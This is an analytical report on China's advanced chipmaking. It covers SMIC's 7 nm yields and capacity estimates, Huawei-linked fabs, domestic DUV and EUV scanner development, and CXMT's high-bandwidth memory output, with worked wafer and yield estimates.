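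SMIC's accounts reveal little about its yields at 7 nm. Its gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The company mainly blamed depreciation, while Chinese press coverage cited in TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) blamed low 7 nm yields. Either explanation could be right, because SMIC doesn't report results for its 7 nm lines separately. By the second quarter of 2026, its net profit had nearly tripled from a year earlier and it was raising prices, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). That profit isn't evidence of good yields, because with so much pricing power SMIC could make good money even if yields were bad.

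The yield figures in circulation are rumours. A press report reposted on SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's "5 nm" process, and an expected price 50% above TSMC's. Wccftech covers a tipster's claim of 60 to 70%, which another leaker thinks is invented. Yield depends on die size, so both rumours could be true if they concern different products. With the simple formula from the first section, 0.3 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 30% for a 400 mm² AI die and 66% for a 140 mm² phone chip. If both rumours concern phone chips, they imply a yield anywhere from about 3% to 36% for the AI die, a range too wide to be useful for estimating Ascend production.

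Huawei's He Tingbo said, according to Caixin, that the folded Kirin's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's. The folded chip contains about 1.3 times as much silicon, and a defect in either layer can ruin it, so the defect density would have to be about a quarter lower just to match the earlier chip's yield. That would be real progress for SMIC. But Huawei hasn't published the yields, and it may have compared the two chips at different stages of production or built more spare circuits into the folded one.

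### The capacity estimates

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. Five months later the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that current output was below 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

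TrendForce gives Nikkei's number of wafers without a time period, as does ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), which carries the Reuters summary. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes it to mean wafers per month. That must be right, since 20,000 wafers a year would not come close to supplying Huawei's phones.

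| Estimate | Wafers a month | Whose factories | Process | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 (end of 2025), 60,000 (2026), 80,000 (2027) | SMIC only | 7 nm and below | Capacity, from a model |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | All of China | 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm level | Output, from unnamed sources |
| UBS, cited by Tom's Hardware | 30,000 to 50,000 | All of China | 28/22 nm and below | Existing capability |

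Patel and colleagues and Nikkei both count production at 7 nm-class nodes and better, so the choice of nodes doesn't explain the gap between their estimates. Coverage makes the gap harder to explain, because Nikkei's estimate is smaller even though it covers the whole country. The estimates are only about two months apart, so timing doesn't explain the gap either.

The two figures probably differ because one is for installed capacity and the other is for actual output. A new line takes months to reach full production, and some machines may not be usable yet. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told investors that the company had bought key equipment early but had not been able to get the machines that go with it, so some of it might not form production lines in 2026. An estimate based on machine purchases could count such equipment before it is in use.

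SMIC is less likely to have had finished lines sitting idle. It reported capacity equivalent to 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month at the end of 2025, and 93.5% utilisation over the year. The unused 6.5% equals roughly 31,000 12-inch wafers a month. If 25,000 of those were at 7 nm, SMIC's other factories together would have had almost no spare capacity.

Two other figures fit Nikkei's lower number better. UBS's range covers every process from 28 nm down, so 7 nm can only be part of it, although the range seems low for a country with so much 28 nm production. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month that year across all its processes. Doubling 7 nm capacity from 20,000 wafers a month would use half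 of that increase, while doubling from 45,000 would exceed it.

### How much of it goes to phones

Working back from the chips Huawei sells gives a rough check on wafer output. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, or about 2.6 million a month. A wafer holds about 449 dies of 140 mm², the size of the Kirin 9030. If 70% of the dies work, the chips for those phones and tablets took about 8,400 wafers a month.

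The same can be done for AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each with two dies of about 400 mm². The table assumes that a fifth of the packages fail, as Epoch AI does for Huawei's 2025 chips, and applies the same defect density to both products.

| Yield of phone chips | Yield of Ascend dies | Wafers a month for phones | Wafers a month for Ascend 950s | Total |
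|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36% | 8,400 | 4,300 | about 13,000 |
| 50% | 14% | 11,700 | 11,300 | about 23,000 |

Phones would then take roughly half of China's advanced wafers by Nikkei's figure, but about a fifth to a quarter of SMIC's by Patel and colleagues' figure. The estimate is crude because it averages over three years in which sales probably grew, and because some cheaper devices may use smaller chips or older processes. The folded Kirin 9050 will need more silicon per phone.

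The total also leaves out chips for Cambricon and SMIC's other AI customers, and any 910C dies that SMIC still makes. Including them could push real production well above 20,000 wafers a month. But Huawei's known products require far fewer than 45,000 wafers a month unless yields are very bad, so 20,000 to 30,000 in early 2026 seems a more plausible estimate of output than either published figure.

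Phones get so many of the wafers because small dies make better business sense while yields are poor, as Patel and colleagues point out. Huawei could still change the split quickly. Moving 5,000 wafers a month from phones to accelerators would roughly double the silicon for Ascend 950s in the 70% case, but it would not produce more finished accelerators in 2026 because Huawei lacks the memory for them.

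Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably mean millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works.

### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs

A second Chinese company may soon join SMIC in making 7 nm chips. Reuters reported in March 2026, citing four unnamed people, that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. The plant belongs to its subsidiary Huali and makes 22 and 28 nm chips. Huali planned to be able to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year. Huawei helped develop the process, and the AI chip designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC in 2023, was using the line for a test version of a chip.

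Ahmad and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If so, Hua Hong can skip much of the development work, though it will still have to raise its own yields. There is little sign yet of volume production. In August James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. When Hua Hong's listed company announced in November that it had completed its purchase of Huali, its chairman cited demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips (Feng 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*).

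Huawei's own network of fabs could matter more than SMIC's, but outsiders know less about it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full production, the three could exceed SMIC's comparable output at the time of the report. That output might have been 20,000 or 45,000 wafers a month, depending on whose estimate is right. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs such plants and that its fabs could overtake SMIC.

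Nikkei names some of the companies involved. PengXinWei serves as a base for Huawei's research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Nikkei describes JHICC as a memory maker where Chinese firms test new equipment, so JHICC adds nothing to logic capacity. A pilot line is used to develop a process and may run very few wafers. None of these reports gives a production figure for any Huawei-linked plant, so it would be premature to add these plants to SMIC's total.

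### The targets of 100,000 and 500,000 wafers

According to Nikkei, China wants to raise its advanced output to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Some of Nikkei's sources also say the government aims to add another 500,000 by 2030.

How hard it would be for China to reach 100,000 wafers a month depends on its starting capacity. If it starts from 45,000, SMIC would get most of the way by reaching the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, and Hua Hong and Huawei could supply the rest. If it starts from under 20,000, it would have to add capacity for at least 40,000 wafers a month in each of two years. That is as much as SMIC planned to add in 2026 across all its process nodes, most of which are much easier to equip.

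If the 2030 target comes on top of the 100,000, China would need about 600,000 advanced wafers a month, close to half of the 1.3 million that heise gives for TSMC's entire production, including older processes. Getting there from 20,000 by the end of 2030 would mean increasing monthly capacity by about 120,000 wafers every year, three times SMIC's planned expansion for 2026. SMIC spent $8.1 billion on expansion in 2025 and expected to spend about the same in 2026, so there is no sign yet in its budget of expansion on that scale. Huawei and the state could pay for other factories, but those would need the same kinds of machines that Zhao says SMIC is already struggling to assemble into complete lines.

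## Can China make the machines its fabs need?

A fab needs hundreds of machines, and if it can't get one kind, the others stand idle. Zhao Haijun made this complaint about SMIC's incomplete lines. The four most important classes are lithography machines, or scanners, which print the pattern; etching machines, which carve it; deposition machines, which add thin films; and inspection machines, which find defects and check whether the layers line up. ASML dominates lithography. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead most of the rest.

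China has made the most progress in etching and deposition machines, which SMIC needs in large numbers for multi-patterning. Naura sells both kinds, and AMEC is best known for etching. SiCarrier, a newer company, makes etching machines and machines that grow crystal layers, according to TrendForce. Chinese companies are weaker in inspection, which limits how fast a fab can raise its yield, and weakest in lithography.

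Public evidence about the newest Chinese machines often comes from announcements. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Naura has developed a two-step etching process for future 3D memory chips. This is some evidence about Naura's research, but not about how many foreign machines Naura has replaced.

The government also uses quotas. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese machine existed. A fab could meet that quota with etching, deposition and cleaning machines and still import every scanner. China still accounted for roughly 30 to 40% of sales at the foreign suppliers Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron in their 2025 financial years.

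### The scanners China has already bought

SMIC's advanced lines depend on ASML's immersion DUV scanners. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that these scanners put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer so that 193 nm light can print finer patterns.

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CTS, an American research centre, estimates China had 343 immersion DUV scanners by the start of 2026. Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025 for more than $13 billion, or about $73 million each. The 2025 figure fits ASML's numbers, since ASML shipped about 130 immersion scanners worldwide that year and China would have taken about two thirds of them. CTS puts China's share at 60 to 70% from early 2024 to early 2026, up from 26% in 2022.

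About 270 of the 343 machines are a single model, the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips. A Russian summary of the CTS report, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), gives an estimate of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year per NXT:1980i, if the fab has the other equipment it needs. The number of wafers needed for this depends on yield. The table assumes 80 dies per wafer and two dies per chip, and ignores packaging losses.

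| | 50% of dies work | 18% of dies work |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month per scanner | about 420 | about 1,160 |
| Scanners for 25,000 wafers a month (roughly early 2026) | 60 | 22 |
| Scanners for 100,000 wafers a month (the target for 2027–28) | 240 | 86 |
| Scanners for 600,000 wafers a month (the highest reading of the 2030 target) | 1,440 | 520 |

These numbers are rough, and SMIC's newer N+3 process needs more exposures per wafer, but they suggest that a shortage of scanners is not what limits China's 7 nm output today. Most of its scanners are probably making memory and older logic chips. China might reach 100,000 wafers a month by taking many of them away from that work, but it would need hundreds more to get near 600,000.

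China's purchases from ASML have slowed in 2026. ASML's finance chief expects China to account for about 20% of system sales this year, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*, while Tom's Hardware puts China at 33% of total sales in 2025. Most of the fall in China's share reflects growth elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* puts ASML's total growth this year at about 36%, so China's spending has probably dropped by a little under a fifth. China's share of system sales recovered from 14% in the second quarter to 23% in the third.

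Some Chinese companies can wait for domestic machines. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting.

### Parts and servicing

Stockpiled scanners still need maintenance. Their lasers and optics wear out, and a scanner that drifts out of alignment ruins the most heavily multi-patterned layers first. ASML's China manager gave an older count of about 1,400 ASML lithography and measuring machines in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*. ASML earned €3.3 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese fabs have also bought upgrades through unofficial channels to get more out of the machines they own.

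This is why the Match Act, one of the bills Congress may add to the defence bill, could matter more than another ban on sales. Its rules on immersion scanners cover servicing and technical help as well as exports, so they could reduce output at existing fabs rather than just slow expansion. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian news report, lists SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei as the companies affected. How quickly output would fall depends on how many spare parts the fabs have stored and how much of the servicing their own engineers can do, and there are no good public figures for either.

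### Chinese immersion scanners

China's best-known domestic immersion scanner comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of SiCarrier. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, though the Financial Times has reported close ties. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that SMIC began testing the machine in September 2025. The scanner can print 28 nm-class chips directly and might reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan was to use it on production lines from 2027.

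In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. That means about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. In September the Financial Times gave a different number, 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reports that number alongside the Reuters figure.

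The two reports may well describe the same machines, so their figures should not be added together. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Even if Aishengna meets its 2027 target, its total of 25 machines would equal about 7% of the ASML immersion scanners already in China.

The machines also contain foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources think the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If so, building some domestic scanners may use up lenses from old ASML machines, and production can't grow far until a Chinese company makes the lenses. Other critical parts come from Japan. Late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have also held back production this year.

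Huawei is funding replacements through its investment arm, which has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a developer of projection lenses, and RSLaser, which makes light sources. SMEE says its own 28 nm immersion scanner, which reportedly uses an RSLaser source, is in the last stage of customer testing. Materials are a separate weakness, as Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

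SMIC has reportedly made 7 nm-level test chips on a Chinese scanner, though engineers are mostly testing the machine on simpler chips, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*. A test chip shows that a scanner can print fine enough lines, but not how many wafers it can process in an hour, how often it breaks down, or how consistent its output is. No one has published those figures for the Chinese machine. ASML's best immersion scanner handles 330 wafers an hour. Each wafer goes through a scanner many times, so a slow one would greatly reduce a fab's output.

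No chipmaker has confirmed using a Chinese immersion scanner in normal production. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*, a Vietnamese article, says that a fab usually spends about a year testing a new kind of scanner against its ASML machines, then at least another year approving it for each layer of a chip. On that schedule, the five machines delivered by July 2026 would enter normal production in mid-2028 at the earliest. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University, said in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that China announced a 193 nm scanner a few years ago but that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

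### What an EUV machine must do

Domestic immersion scanners would let China build more 7 nm-class lines, but they would not make its chips any denser. For that it needs EUV, which can print in one exposure what DUV needs several to make. An EUV machine works roughly like this:

1. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000 °C. The plasma gives off 13.5 nm light.
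2. A large curved mirror collects the light. Tin debris would soon coat the mirror, so a flow of hydrogen helps keep it clean.
3. More mirrors carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer. Air and glass both absorb 13.5 nm light, so the machine needs a vacuum and can't use ordinary lenses.
4. Motorised stages move the mask and wafer in step while the light scans the pattern across.

The mirrors are a large part of the difficulty. Even a very good one reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The source must therefore be very powerful, and small flaws in the mirrors waste light or blur the pattern.

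### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen (carried in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). A team of former ASML engineers finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's designs. It fills almost a whole factory floor. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

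Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The team has taken parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, and it uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness is optics, because it can't buy mirrors as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML. The Changchun Institute of Optics has fed EUV light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

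News since then has been about smaller projects. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The start-up Langdao Silex displayed a light source without switching it on, so there is only the company's word that it produces more than 15 watts and that 90% of its parts are domestic. Langdao hopes to sell the technology within three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

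*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November to develop its light source. It plans to use solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers the industry commonly uses, and mirrors built from many small segments. EUVIC says its prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and to develop light-sensitive coatings. Both are useful applications, but they need far less power than a production scanner. The funding is less than 3% of the price of one ASML EUV machine.

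None of this is news that the Shenzhen machine has made a chip.

### From prototype to factory

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines first went on sale in 2019. The light source alone took much of that time:

| Year | ASML's EUV source power |
|---|---|
| 2007 | about 10 watts |
| 2012 | up to 11 watts |
| 2013 | about 40 watts |
| 2018–19 | about 250 watts |

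Langdao's 15 watts is only 6% of the power that ASML needed for high-volume production. It is similar to ASML's early figures, but Langdao seems to measure the light at the plasma, while ASML measures it after the collecting mirror, where less of it remains. Langdao's figure would be lower if measured there.

If China took as long as ASML did, the Shenzhen prototype would lead to commercial chips in about 2043, or in 2034 at twice ASML's speed. The official target of 2028 and the insiders' date of 2030 are for making working chips on a prototype, which is much easier than building a machine that a fab can run all day. ASML's history therefore casts less doubt on those dates than on whether meeting them would soon change China's chip output.

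There are reasons to expect China to develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, points out that commercial EUV machines now exist. China's engineers therefore know which approach works, and some of them helped to develop it. But ASML could buy the best lasers and optics, while China has to develop its own or find them second-hand.

### When the machines might arrive

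Published forecasts differ by a decade or more, partly because they are about different milestones.

| Forecast | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | By 2030 | Working machines by 2030, but not in volume |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Commercial scale in the mid-2030s | – |
| UBS, September 2026 | Volume production in two to five years | Not within ten years |
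| Epoch AI, 2026 | Advanced lithography machines probably after 2030 | Probably after 2030 |

Patel and Epoch AI both expect China to lack EUV machines in volume for the rest of the decade, and Epoch AI concludes that SMIC won't be able to print anything denser than a 5 nm-class chip before 2031. They differ more on DUV. If Patel is right, China could keep adding 7 nm-class lines after 2030 even with no more machines from ASML.

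The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its forecast a month before the news about Aishengna. The forecast could still be right, because five machines under test are not commercial scale, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, presents the news as an embarrassment for the group's forecast. The forecast would look much too slow if 20 Chinese scanners were in normal production by 2029.

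The best argument for faster progress is how the work is organised. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as project manager for the DUV effort (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). A scanner improves through long use in a real fab, but fabs normally have little reason to risk their wafers on an unproven one. Huawei has the money to support suppliers and can try machines on its own lines. Lin also thinks export controls push Chinese fabs to work with domestic toolmakers, which could make progress quicker than outsiders expect.

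ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, agrees that losing access to its machines would further motivate China, but he says China still has "a very, very long way to go". Both claims suit ASML, which wants to keep selling to China and to reassure its investors. The Korean academics Jo interviewed, who have less at stake, doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that some announcements are meant to weaken support for export controls or attract funding.

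China's stockpile of ASML scanners gives Chinese toolmakers several years to improve their machines before fabs depend on them. It also lets fabs put off the costly work of testing those machines on real products, unless Beijing or Huawei makes them do it. If ASML's servicing ended, fabs could no longer put off that testing, but they would have fewer good machines to earn money on while they learned to use the Chinese ones.

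## Why is high-bandwidth memory the tightest limit?

CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in huge quantities without EUV machines, so the lithography gap doesn't explain why China is so short of HBM. Prices give an idea of how short it is. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 differ mainly in their memory. In September 2026 the 950PR, which has slower memory, sold for a little over 80,000 yuan. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the faster-memory 950DT, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard. That is about three times as much for the same arithmetic speed, and the 950DT quote had risen by 20 to 50% in two months. HBM is scarce everywhere, which explains part of the rise, but Chinese buyers also pay several times the foreign price on the grey market.

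### How manufacturers build a stack

A modern HBM stack has 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. Manufacturers build it roughly like this:

1. A memory fab makes the DRAM dies. It also etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide into the silicon and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry signals up and down the finished stack.
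2. Machines test the dies on the wafer, so that only good ones go into a stack.
3. A grinder thins the wafer from the back until the vias reach the surface. Dies for 16-high stacks end up about 50 micrometres thick, a fifteenth of the thickness of a normal wafer.
4. A bonding machine piles up the dies. In SK hynix's method, it tacks each die down with heat, then heats the whole pile to finish all the joints together. A liquid moulding compound fills the gaps.
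5. The manufacturer tests the finished stack.

Very thin dies crack and warp easily, and a tall stack is hard to cool. The dies can't be thicker because the stack has to fit under the same cooling plate as the processor next to it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the industry standard for HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, allows a total height of 775 micrometres.

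As in packaging, a failed joint usually wastes the good parts around it, and taller stacks have more joints. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of surviving the stacking, 70% of 8-high stacks work, but only 58% of 12-high stacks and 49% of 16-high ones do. Testing the dies beforehand is essential. If only 35% of the dies on a wafer were good and the manufacturer stacked them without testing them, about one 8-high stack in 4,400 would contain only good dies.

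In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 using these same yields, 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking, which give an overall yield of about 25%. They expect a lower yield for 12-high stacks.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to figures from the American memory maker Micron in S&P Global (2026). Wang and colleagues also put the ratio above three.

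Part of the difference is that HBM dies are bigger for the same capacity, because the vias and the very wide interface take up room. The rest comes from lower yield. SK hynix yields around 70% on HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, while a mature process for ordinary DRAM yields 85 to 90%. If Micron's ratio includes losses of that size, yield explains a factor of only about 1.25, and area explains the remaining factor of 2.4.

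CXMT's ratio is probably much worse. 聯合新聞網's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產*, a Taiwanese report from October 2025, puts CXMT's yield on ordinary DDR5 memory above 80%. If its HBM yields 25% and the HBM dies need 2.4 times as much area per bit as DDR5, CXMT gives up seven or eight bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM.

CXMT has a strong commercial reason to go slowly on HBM while ordinary memory is selling at record prices, in addition to the technical difficulty. Its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM, and its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. In The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, said that CXMT can't yet mass-produce HBM profitably. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to make more HBM, partly because the government will push it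 to.

### CXMT at the end of 2026

CXMT has plenty of wafers but turns very few of them into HBM. Its two fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Wang and colleagues expect a total of 350,000 a month by the end of the year, and fabs under construction or in planning could take CXMT past 600,000.

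CXMT's HBM has also been late before. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, which is two generations older than HBM3, counting HBM2E. But Wang and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2025 only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers went to HBM, and Huawei was still relying on its stockpile of foreign HBM.

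CXMT next planned to reach full production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. In April 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough HBM3 materials and parts for samples, and would miss its target of starting mass production in the first half of the year. An industry source doubted that it would start in 2026 at all.

HBM3E, however, arrived early. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT had begun making it in small quantities by the summer. This was risk production, an early run before a manufacturer has fully approved its process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* lists Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, among the companies testing it. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 because customers wanted something more competitive for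 2027. If CXMT did skip HBM3, the HBM3 delay was partly due to a change of plan.

Reuters reported the first yield figures in October, in an article published by The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Two unnamed people put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and one expected limited production within two months. The range includes the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled for HBM3, but Reuters doesn't explain whether the figures cover the whole process or only one stage. If they cover only stacking, and a third of the dies pass their own test, the overall yield would be below 10%.

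CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in testing. That makes sense if CXMT built it on the same 16 nm-class process as its HBM3 samples, since Zakaria (2025) judged in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that this process was good enough for HBM3 but not for later generations.

The main problems for these generations seem to be ones that take practice to solve, such as keeping thin dies flat and finding a moulding compound that suits the process, rather than a lack of machines. SK hynix developed its compound with the Japanese company Namics over several years and has exclusive use of it. Zakaria finds that Chinese companies already make suitable machines for etching the vias, and that US controls don't cover the bonding machines. Wang and colleagues are less willing to rule out equipment as a cause, because CXMT's yields were apparently low even on ordinary DRAM.

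Later generations of HBM would be harder to make. HBM4 works best with a base die made on an advanced logic process, and making those dies would use SMIC wafers that are also needed for accelerators and phones. Zakaria thinks CXMT could make a slower HBM4 with a simpler base die but would find HBM4E difficult without EUV.

CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). It is due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. These units are probably wafers, because 30,000 stacks a month would need fewer than 2,000 wafers, which is very little for such an expensive plant. This estimate assumes that a wafer holds about 528 dies of 120 mm², a plausible size for an HBM die, and that 25% of them work, which is enough for 16 or 17 8-high stacks.

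### XMC and YMTC

Since early 2024, XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, but nobody has confirmed any production. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. This assumption looks generous because CXMT is forecast to make 30,000 wafers a month, so XMC's line would have to run at full capacity to make a tenth as much.

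YMTC, which controlled XMC until July 2026, mainly makes flash storage. It is testing ordinary low-power DRAM on about 5,000 wafers a month and plans to use about half of its third fab for DRAM. It doesn't appear to make HBM, but it has years of experience bonding whole wafers together, which could be useful if HBM moves to that method.

### The wafer forecast and what has happened since

Most estimates of China's future HBM supply are based on one forecast by Wang and colleagues. It gives the number of wafers a month that CXMT will start for HBM by the end of each year. The last two columns convert these wafer counts into 8-high stacks, assuming 120 mm² dies.

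| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Stacks a month at 25% yield | Stacks a month at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 80,000 | 230,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 500,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 910,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.65 million | 4.6 million |

Matching SK hynix's yield would almost triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers. At the 36% logic yield used earlier, one SMIC wafer gives enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. The 950DT takes four HBM stacks, so those 25 chips need about 100 stacks. Making them would take about six wafers at CXMT's yield, or just over two at SK hynix's.

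No one has published a measured count of CXMT's HBM wafers, but reports from 2026 suggest that the company is behind the forecast. CXMT has described its production as limited, which it would be unlikely to do if it were starting 30,000 wafers a month in December, and the Shanghai plant is only now due to open. CXMT may be starting wafers now for stacks it will finish next spring, so its wafer starts could be closer to the forecast than its deliveries suggest. Its other packaging partners, such as Tongfu, could also package some of the stacks.

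Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would build 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, which would take at least 58,000 wafers at 25% yield. With Epoch's five-month lag, CXMT and XMC would have had to start nearly all of those wafers before August, when CXMT was only beginning small-scale HBM3E production. The estimate looks too high, unless CXMT was making a special memory for Huawei that its suppliers and other customers didn't know about.

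If the whole schedule slips by a year, CXMT will be starting 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028 instead of 100,000. But at a 45% yield, 55,000 wafers would produce almost as many stacks as 100,000 would at 25%.

### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei could be the customer for such a special memory. It has announced two of its own, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, and calls both HBM. It hasn't named a manufacturer for either, and it doesn't own a memory fab.

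HiBL 1.0, the memory in the 950PR, is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR. A purported photograph of the chip also shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM's short, dense wiring.

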